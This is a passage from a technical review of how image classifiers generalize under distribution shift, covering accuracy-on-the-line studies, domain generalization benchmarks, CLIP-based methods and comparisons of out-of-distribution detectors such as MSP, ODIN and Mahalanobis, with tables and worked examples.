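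| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy falls under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, regularisation, training length or amount of training data changed its accuracy, but models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy under shift.

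Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's height above this line, converted back to ordinary accuracy. If a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% ID accuracy should have 81.5% accuracy under shift, and one with 95% should have 87.5%. A new method that moves a model along the line from 90% to 95% ID accuracy improves its accuracy under shift by six points, but the method's effective robustness is zero because any other way of reaching 95% would have done the same. If the model had reached 90% under shift with the same 95% ID accuracy, the effective robustness would be 2.5 points.

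Under some shifts, in-distribution (ID) accuracy and shifted accuracy did not follow a line. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. With Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears and when it should fail. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution around y·μ with the same spread σ in all d directions. The shift multiplies the mean by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracies

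acc_ID = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

acc_shifted = Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) )

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. Every classifier therefore falls close to the same line, Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID), however it was trained. The remaining deviation from this line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

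The argument fails if the model has information about Δ, for instance from pretraining on other data. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the spread, not just its size, as Gaussian noise does to photographs. To test this second case, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both ID and shifted data. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on iWildCam they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet has more varied camera angles than the iWildCam training set, which would help with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above. They also tested ImageNet models zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10. These models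 lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than the line predicts, so part of the usual drop comes from fitting the CIFAR-10 training set.

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) checked how general the line is, using 36 datasets in ten groups. The datasets within each group have the same classes. For example, the PACS group shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network fine-tuned on one of these four datasets can be tested on any of the other three, which gives 12 pairs of ID and shifted data. The ten groups give 172 pairs in total.

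They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks from nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, training length and augmentation. They trained either the whole network or just its last layer, using all the training data, 100 images per class or ten images per class.

Plotting ID accuracy against accuracy under shift for each pair gave four patterns.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | Consequence for choosing a model |
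|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Nearly all pairs in OfficeHome and DomainNet (objects in several visual styles); FMoW; iWildCam | The model with the best ID accuracy is a good choice |
| Vertical line | SVIRO (simulated car interiors); Camelyon17; some pairs in PACS and in VLCS (photographs from four collections) | Models with equal ID accuracy differ widely under shift, so choosing requires other information |
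| Flat line near zero | Some pairs in Terra Incognita (animals at camera traps); DomainNet from infographics to quick drawings | No candidate works, so better selection cannot help |
| No trend | Other pairs in Terra Incognita | ID accuracy is no guide |

In the cases that form a vertical line, the training data do not determine which features a network relies on, and networks that look equally good have learned different ones. Wenzel and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that the ID task is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it were, the same architectures should come out on top under every shift, but their order was largely random from one pair to the next. Effective robustness is of little use in these cases because there is no reliable line to measure it from.

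The pattern depends on the models and training data as well as the test images. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.89 between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift on Terra Incognita, where Wenzel and colleagues had found a flat line or no trend. The later study trained on three camera locations at once instead of one, and its 2,980 models included networks trained from scratch. Correlations tend to be stronger when models vary more in quality, so a high correlation across thousands of mixed models may not help in choosing among a few good ones.

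### Architecture, augmentation and fine-tuning

The table gives the average errors of the nine architectures in percent. The standard errors are about 0.5 points on ID data and 0.8 points under shift.

| Architecture | ID error | Error under shift | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeiT (transformer) | 10.1 | 36.4 | 26.3 |
| Swin (transformer) | 11.1 | 37.1 | 26.0 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 12.4 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
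| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 12.4 | 40.6 | 28.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 (convolutional) | 12.9 | 40.7 | 27.7 |
| gMLP (mixer) | 14.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| ResMLP (mixer) | 13.4 | 41.3 | 27.9 |
| MLP-Mixer (mixer) | 14.2 | 42.5 | 28.2 |
| DenseNet-169 (convolutional) | 14.5 | 44.3 | 29.8 |

The architectures rank in almost the same order in both error columns, so ID accuracy would predict most of the difference between them under shift. ViT-B and ResNet-50 are an exception, because they have the same ID error but differ by about two points under shift.

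These averages count all 172 pairs equally, so more than half the weight falls on one kind of simulated image, the 90 pairs from SVIRO's ten car models. DeiT still leads DenseNet if each of the ten groups counts equally, with an error under shift of 45% against 52%. But within groups, the order on ID data can change under shift. On PACS, DenseNet had a lower ID error than MLP-Mixer (6.1% against 9.1%) but a higher error under shift (52.3% against 46.9%), though with standard errors of about three points.

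Wenzel and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of architectures. They fine-tuned all the networks in the same way, but the networks differed in pretraining procedure and sometimes in pretraining data. For example, DeiT is essentially a Vision Transformer with a different training recipe, and it did better than ViT-B even though ViT-B had seen more pretraining images. A gap of this size between two other rows could equally come from the training recipe rather than the architecture.

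Augmentation during fine-tuning generally raised accuracy on in-distribution, corrupted and shifted images. Wenzel and colleagues tried RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of an image. The gains were largest under shift and when training images were scarce, with a partial exception for accuracy at 100 images per class. Fine-tuning the whole network worked better than training only the last layer on most tasks when all the training data was used. With ten images per class, training only the last layer was better on 40% of tasks, presumably because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

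### Corruption and adversarial tests as substitutes

Someone without naturally shifted data might test a model on artificially corrupted images or on adversarial ones, which contain tiny changes chosen to make the classifier fail. Networks that do well on these tests also tend to do well under natural shift. But they tend to have high accuracy on familiar data too, which alone could explain the connection.

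Wenzel and colleagues separate the two with an adjusted predictiveness score. For each of the 172 pairs, they fit a straight line that predicts each network's error under shift from its ID error. They subtract this prediction from the actual error under shift, and the residual shows whether the network did better or worse than predicted. They then compute the rank correlation between these residuals and the networks' results on the test of interest, such as error on corrupted images. The score is the average of these correlations over all pairs, weighted so that each of the ten groups has the same influence.

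Before the adjustment, error on corrupted images had an average correlation of 0.44 with error under natural shift, close to the 0.49 for ID error. After the adjustment, the correlation fell to 0.01. Adversarial error also added almost nothing. Taori and colleagues found a similarly weak link between synthetic and natural robustness on ImageNet, and these results extend that finding to fine-tuned networks on many other tasks.

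An average near zero can still hide useful correlations on particular datasets. Wenzel and colleagues found that corruption tests were more informative for networks trained on drawings or simulations and tested on photographs than for the reverse. The most reliable predictor was accuracy on a different shifted dataset from the same group, which kept much of its value after the adjustment. For someone deploying a classifier in new hospitals, labelled images from even one other hospital are probably worth more than a large set of artificial corruptions. (Calibration on ID data, which they also measured, carried over to shifted data worse than any other metric.)

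### When higher ID accuracy means lower accuracy under shift

Wenzel and colleagues never saw out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fall as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose, and concluded that people who want a more robust model should mainly try to reduce ID error. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) dispute both the finding and the advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*.

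Accuracy under shift can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises if the training data contain a spurious feature, one that predicts the label there but not elsewhere. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of cows photographed on pasture and camels on sand. A model could learn that any animal on green grass is a cow. Relying more on the grass would improve its accuracy on similar photographs but reduce its accuracy on photographs of cows at the beach.

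Teney and colleagues prove that a linear model can show this trade-off. In their setting, some features have a fixed relation to the target y, while a spurious feature is a copy of y with noise whose size changes under shift. Suppose the stable features alone leave a squared error of 1 on both kinds of data, and the noise in the copy has a variance of 1 in training. The best fit gives the copy a weight of one half, which cuts the ID error to 0.5. If the noise variance then rises to 9, the error under shift is

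0.5² · 1 + 0.5² · 9 = 2.5

Adding the feature has halved the ID error and made the error under shift two and a half times as large.

To look for such cases in real data, Teney and colleagues took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the makers of Camelyon17 trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the data), producing 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital, although the range of ID accuracy was narrow.

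They then trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty whenever two in a group relied on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range, and the falling trend became obvious. On some of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell as the classifier fitted the training hospitals more closely.

Teney and colleagues also show how earlier work could have missed this. They plotted all ten networks together, keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs. Instead of falling lines, the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had found, because differences between the networks hid the trend within each one.

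They found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. On two of them, Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and a collection of scientific papers from different years, the epoch with the best ID accuracy typically did not have the best accuracy under shift.

The two studies' results are compatible because they compared different sets of models. Wenzel and colleagues mostly compared architectures and training settings, while the Camelyon17 experiment followed one network's last layer through training. ID accuracy may therefore be useful for choosing between a DenseNet and a DeiT, but a poor guide to when to stop training either one. Teney and colleagues also note that the best published methods on Camelyon17 beat all their own classifiers on both ID and shifted data, so the trade-off is not a fixed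 limit of the dataset. They don't claim to know how common inverse correlations are, but since nobody can tell in advance which pattern a new task will follow, they advise tracking accuracy on more than one distribution.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to turn the correlation negative.

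Across models, accuracy under shift can also rise with ID accuracy on a whole test set but fall with it on part of that set. Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such subsets in standard benchmarks. They recorded which of up to 4,200 models classified each shifted image correctly, then used an optimiser to select the images on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ID accuracy. They measured the final correlation on models they had not used in the selection.

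On a chest X-ray task, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on 71,433 images from a new source was 0.86. For a selected 55,000 of those images (77%), it was −0.60, so accuracy on the other 23% must have risen enough to outweigh the decline on the selected images. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, a subset of half the comments had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, but on PACS the largest such subset was only 6% of the images.

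The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method did not just pick out difficult examples. The result proves that large groups of images exist on which better models do worse, but the method was designed to find the worst case, so a hospital's patients may not resemble such a group. The X-ray subset did differ from the full set in recognisable ways, such as having more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

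### Ordinary training against specialised methods

If spurious features cause failures under shift, methods that suppress them should help. Domain generalization develops such methods. Researchers train a model on data from several domains, such as several hospitals, and test it on a domain that was not in the training data. The usual baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training to minimise the average error on the pooled data.

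*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, using their test suite, DomainBed. Results from earlier papers were hard to compare because the papers used different networks and ways of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and test domain, and ran the whole study three times with new random choices throughout, training 45,900 networks in total.

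The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, in percent, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | Nothing | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier is optimal in every domain | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
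| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |
| Mixup | Blends images from different domains | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MLDG | Trains the model to adapt across domains | 68.2 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 66.8 |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions with a statistical distance | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
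| DANN | Makes features from different domains hard to tell apart | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |

No method's average was more than 0.2 points above that of ordinary training (ERM). The best method also varied by dataset. Mixup led on Office-Home, MMD on Terra Incognita, and CORAL and MLDG on DomainNet. With a ResNet-50, strong augmentation and careful tuning, ERM beat the best published averages on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, it reached 85.7%, compared with the best published average of 84.5%. They say their result does not refute the earlier methods, which might also improve with the same techniques.

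The averages hide how much model selection matters on Coloured MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label but the strength or direction of that relation changes between domains. With settings chosen on validation data from the training domains, IRM, which was designed for this kind of problem, scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on data from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM only to 58.5%. IRM could suppress the misleading colour, but validation data from the training domains did not identify the settings that did so. Teney and colleagues raise the same objection to studies that select models by accuracy on the training domains, since this discards any model that trades some ID accuracy for better accuracy under shift.

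In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the benchmarks are unsuitable for this comparison. Removing spurious features can only help if the shift makes them harmful. The paper derives conditions under which a benchmark tests whether removing them helps, and shows that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. On most popular benchmarks, the two are strongly positively correlated. On this view, ordinary training does well on DomainBed partly because the spurious features it relies on are still useful in the test domains, so its results there would be poor evidence that it is safe where those features fail.

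### Pretrained and vision-language models

In recent results with the original ResNet-50, ordinary training (ERM) still outperforms the older methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ERM averages 59.8% accuracy on four DomainBed datasets, compared with 58.1% for CORAL and 52.2% for both IRM and DANN. A newer method, SAGM, averages 61.9%. ERM also averages 61.9% when a small DeiT replaces the ResNet-50, although this change lowers its accuracy on Terra Incognita from 47.2% to 42.0%. A method's score can differ considerably between studies. MMD scores 20.5% on DomainNet in this comparison but scored 39.4% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, although both used a ResNet-50 and selected settings on the training domains.

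Many newer studies start from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, with similar vectors for matching pairs, so it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, vision-language models like CLIP took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy under shift. The best of them reached 87%. The best self-supervised model, which learns from images without labels, reached 79% even with large-scale pretraining.

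Specialised methods seem to gain more over ordinary fine-tuning when they start from CLIP than they did on DomainBed. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 79.0% for its method, 74.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 70.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning. The method in *SHED* (2026) improves on ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 2.7% over five benchmarks. However, both results come from the papers that introduced the methods, and nobody has yet repeated the comparisons with equal tuning for every method.

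Larger models leave less room to improve accuracy. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tests a method that also uses information about which domain an image belongs to. On PACS, ordinary training of a linear classifier on CLIP's features gives 95.0%, 96.7% and 98.6% accuracy for three increasingly capable versions of CLIP, and the method's advantage over this baseline becomes marginal for the largest. With a baseline that high, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between methods.

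High scores may also arise because the test data are already familiar to the model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that very large pretraining sets may contain the test domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined this on five DomainBed datasets by finding, for each test image, the most similar image in a pretraining set of 400 million. The similarity between the two images only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

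A much better predictor was how close CLIP placed an image to its correct label before fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning was almost zero for the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues split the datasets by this measure. On the well-matched images, recent methods sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain. On the poorly matched images, all methods did badly, and the newer CLIPood was slightly worse than a combination of two older methods. Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pre-training, and there is little sign that fine-tuning helps with images CLIP had not already learned to match to their labels.

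Salaudeen and colleagues found falling trends for ordinary classifiers but not for vision-language models without fine-tuning. On the same selected images, the correlation between these models' ID accuracy and their accuracy under shift ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They caution that this is not evidence of robustness, because the models were not fine-tuned on either set. Both sets may be unfamiliar to the models, or both may have appeared in pretraining.

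Fine-tuning can bring back a trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on images in which a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. As training included more spurious features, both models improved on images with spurious features they had not seen, but got worse on images without misleading features.

Accuracy on familiar data may also be an incomplete guide to accuracy under shift for vision-language models that reason in several steps. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how well each step is based on what is visible, in eight models on three benchmarks. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with how much accuracy a model kept under shift, and 0.68 after adjusting for accuracy. In the study by Wenzel and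 colleagues, corruption tests were no longer predictive after a similar adjustment. But the 24 data points count each of the eight models three times, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with 24 separate models.

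## Why the best OOD detector depends on the data and the training recipe

OOD detectors look for images that belong to none of the training classes. Researchers have proposed dozens, but comparisons using the same networks on many datasets find that none performs best on all of them. Even when the architecture stays the same, the ranking changes with the training data, the OOD data, label quality and the training recipe.

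### How three kinds of detector score an image

Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier. In the formulas below, a lower score indicates a more unusual image.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, uses the classifier's confidence as its score. It works if the classifier spreads probability across classes when an image is unfamiliar.

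ODIN also uses the top probability, but with two changes. It first shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability, on the theory that familiar images respond more to this than unfamiliar ones. It then divides the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T))

S_ODIN(x) = max_c exp(z_c(x̂) / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k(x̂) / T)

When T is this large, the exponentials are almost straight lines, and the score is approximately

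S_ODIN ≈ (1/C) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean) / T)

where C is the number of classes. ODIN therefore ranks images by how far the top logit stands above the average logit, whereas MSP depends mostly on its lead over the closest rivals. Suppose that one image has logits of 8, 4 and 0 and another has 6, 1 and 1. The second has the higher confidence (0.987 against 0.982), but the first has the higher ODIN score, because its top logit is 4 above the mean and the other's is only 3.3 above.

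Distance-based detectors ignore the probabilities and use the features h(x), the activations in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary within classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

S_Maha(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

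Σ⁻¹ rescales deviations by the features' usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated one has 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature but 16 in the second. A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) instead stores the training features and measures the ordinary distance to the closest ones, whatever their class. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cloud, but it needs memory for all the training features.

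### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The OOD images came from the other datasets and from collections of faces, scenes and objects. They did not tune the detectors on OOD samples, so they ran ODIN with T = 1,000 and without its change to the pixels.

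They then repeated the comparison with networks trained on a tenth of the data. The table counts the pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---:|---:|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 has 512 features in its last hidden layer, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. Results from their own detector, POD, support this explanation. POD averages the ordinary squared distance to 20 training images from each class and uses the smallest average, so it needs no covariance matrix. It beat Mahalanobis on only four pairs with all the data but on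 ten with a tenth of it.

Counting wins hides how large they are. With all the data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on five of the six pairs where SVHN was the training set, but always by less than one percentage point of AUROC. With a tenth of the data it won only three pairs, two of them by about 30 points. In both, the OOD images were house numbers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 89.7% with Mahalanobis and 55.5% with ODIN, and those trained on CIFAR-100 had 82.3% and 52.8%. Anyone expecting house numbers should therefore choose the detector that lost most of the comparisons. (The overall reversal also survived when both detectors could tune on OOD samples, with Mahalanobis winning 11 pairs and then 6.)

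### Two small examples

Tajwar and colleagues constructed two artificial datasets of points in a plane to show that the inconsistency is not only due to implementation details. The same effects appear with points on a line. Suppose a classifier separates classes A and B at position 0, with confidence 1/(1 + e^(−|x|)) at position x, and a distance detector measures how far x is from the nearest training point.

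In dataset 1, class A has training points at −5, −4 and −3, class B has training points at 3, 4 and 5, and an OOD point lies at 12. In dataset 2, class A has training points at −14, −11 and −8 and an outlier at −4, class B has training points at 4, 7 and 10, and the OOD point lies at −3.

| Dataset | Test point | Position | Confidence | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
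| 1 | ID, class A | −4.5 | 0.989 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ID, class B | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.5 |
| 1 | OOD | 12 | 0.999994 | 7 |
| 2 | ID, class A | −9.5 | 0.99993 | 1.5 |
| 2 | ID, class B | 5.5 | 0.996 | 1.5 |
| 2 | OOD | −3 | 0.953 | 1 |

Confidence fails completely in dataset 1 because it rises with distance from the boundary, which gives the OOD point the highest confidence of all. The distance detector easily flags the point because it is nowhere near any training point. In dataset 2, the OOD point lies close to the boundary, so its low confidence correctly marks it as OOD. But it also lies next to the outlier, so a distance detector scores it as less likely to be OOD than ordinary members of either class.

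In the original versions, MSP had an AUROC of 0% on the first dataset and 100% on the second, while the nearest-point distance had 100% and 32.5% respectively. Neither failure shows up in classification accuracy, because a linear classifier and a distance-based one both labelled every ID test point correctly.

Averaging the distances within each class solves the problem in dataset 2. A single outlier no longer matters, because the OOD point is on average 6.25 from the points of class A, compared with 3.25 for the test point at −9.5. In the original version, averaging within each class raised the AUROC to 100%, but averaging over both classes lowered it to 0% because the OOD points lay between them. On real images, the better way to average depended on the OOD images. For networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, averaging within classes was much better at detecting house numbers (76.2% against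 44.1%), while averaging over all classes was better at detecting scenes (82.7% against 77.4%).

### Larger datasets and newer detectors

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested nearly 40 methods on four benchmarks and found that none was best on all of them. It divides OOD data into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from the training data, and far-OOD, which is easier. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the post-hoc detectors.

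| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

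Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a background distance computed from all the training images together. ReAct caps unusually large activations before the network computes its logits, and ASH removes most of the activations and adjusts the rest. ASH was the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet but one of the worst on CIFAR-10, where even MSP beat it by more than 12 points. On near-OOD data, nearest neighbour led for CIFAR-10 but did worse than MSP for ImageNet.

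The CIFAR-10 results also come from a different network (ResNet-18) than the ImageNet results (ResNet-50), but architecture can't explain the whole reversal. With a ResNet-18 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, ASH beat nearest neighbour on both near-OOD data (82.4% against 81.6%) and far-OOD data (93.9% against 93.2%).

The ranking of detectors also changes with the architecture, even on the same dataset. Two transformers were about five points more accurate on ImageNet than the ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at OOD detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis did much better. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks because their developers designed them for that architecture.

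How well methods that change training perform also depends on the dataset. LogitNorm, which stops the network from lowering its loss by enlarging all its logits, reached 92.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc detector. On ImageNet it reached 74.6%, below plain MSP.

All these tests use ordinary ID images. *OpenOOD v1.5* also ran a version whose ID images included corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes. A detector should accept these images, but most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC on near-OOD data, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A detector that does well on the standard test may therefore reject many images for their style or quality even though they belong to classes it was trained on.

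### Errors in the training labels

Standard benchmarks use classifiers trained on carefully labelled data. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied the effect of wrong labels. They trained 396 classifiers of three architectures on 22 sets of labels and applied 20 detectors to each classifier. Some of the label errors were made by real annotators and others were artificial. The table gives the median AUROC over seven OOD datasets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with real annotators' errors.

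| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 87.9 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 86.3 |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 91.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| ReAct | 90.9 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

GRAM measures how strongly pairs of features occur together at several layers of the network and compares the values with the range seen in training. Of these five detectors, Mahalanobis was best with clean labels, nearest neighbour with 9% label errors, Mahalanobis with 17%, and GRAM with 40%. The differences between detectors are often small, so the order may partly be chance. But Mahalanobis dropped eight points even when only 9% of the labels were wrong.

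The best detector also depends on how the classes are defined. CIFAR-100 labels the same images with either 100 narrow classes or 20 broad ones. With broad classes and clean labels, nearest neighbour scored 84.2%, while a version of Mahalanobis that combines several layers scored 79.3%. With narrow classes, this version of Mahalanobis did better, scoring 84.9% to nearest neighbour's 83.3%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that many of these failures occur because most detectors confuse OOD images with ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Wrong labels make this worse because the classifier then gets more ID images wrong.

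### Fifty-six ways to train one network

Comparisons between datasets or architectures change several things at once. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates the training recipe by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, and applies 21 post-hoc detectors to each. The eight OOD datasets range from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

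The recipes include different augmentations, self-supervised learning and adversarial training (training on adversarial images). The table shows a selection of these recipes. AUROC is averaged over all detectors and OOD datasets, and all figures are percentages.

| Training recipe | ID accuracy | ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong adversarial training | 62.9 | 9.1 | 79.9 |
| Ordinary training | 75.9 | 3.5 | 88.9 |
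| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4 | 6.5 | 79.0 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 20.4 | 84.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 18.8 | 79.7 |
| Recipe C1 from the timm library | 79.8 | 22.1 | 83.1 |
| Recipe D from the timm library | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |

Earlier studies often found that more accurate classifiers are better at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues found this only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level the original ResNet-50 recipe reaches. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level and −0.082 above it. Over the whole range it was 0.04, which hides the difference between the two parts.

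The correlation of −0.082 is small, but it seems to come from thousands of individual results, one for each combination of network, detector and OOD dataset, so differences in difficulty between the OOD datasets would mask much of the effect. Averages for whole networks show larger losses. TorchVision 2, the most accurate recipe, had a lower mean AUROC than an adversarially trained network whose accuracy was 18 points lower. Recipes with nearly equal accuracy can also differ in detection. AugMix, MixUp and contrastive learning differ by less than half a point in accuracy but by more than ten points in AUROC.

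The rise at lower accuracies comes mainly from adversarially trained networks, so the cause may be adversarial training rather than accuracy. A network trained only on restyled images had an accuracy of 60.2% but a mean AUROC of 84.7%, well above that of the adversarially trained network in the table.

ID calibration did not reliably predict OOD detection performance either. The rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was −0.17, so networks with a lower ECE were slightly better at detection, but this was almost entirely due to the adversarially trained networks. Recipes C1 and D had almost the same AUROC, although their ECEs were 22.1% and 3.0%.

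### Why accuracy matters more to some detectors

Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each detector separates OOD images from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones. They also measured how well the same score separates correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Correct ID against OOD | Incorrect ID against OOD | Correct against incorrect ID |
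|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the first two columns:

AUROC = accuracy · AUROC_correct + (1 − accuracy) · AUROC_incorrect

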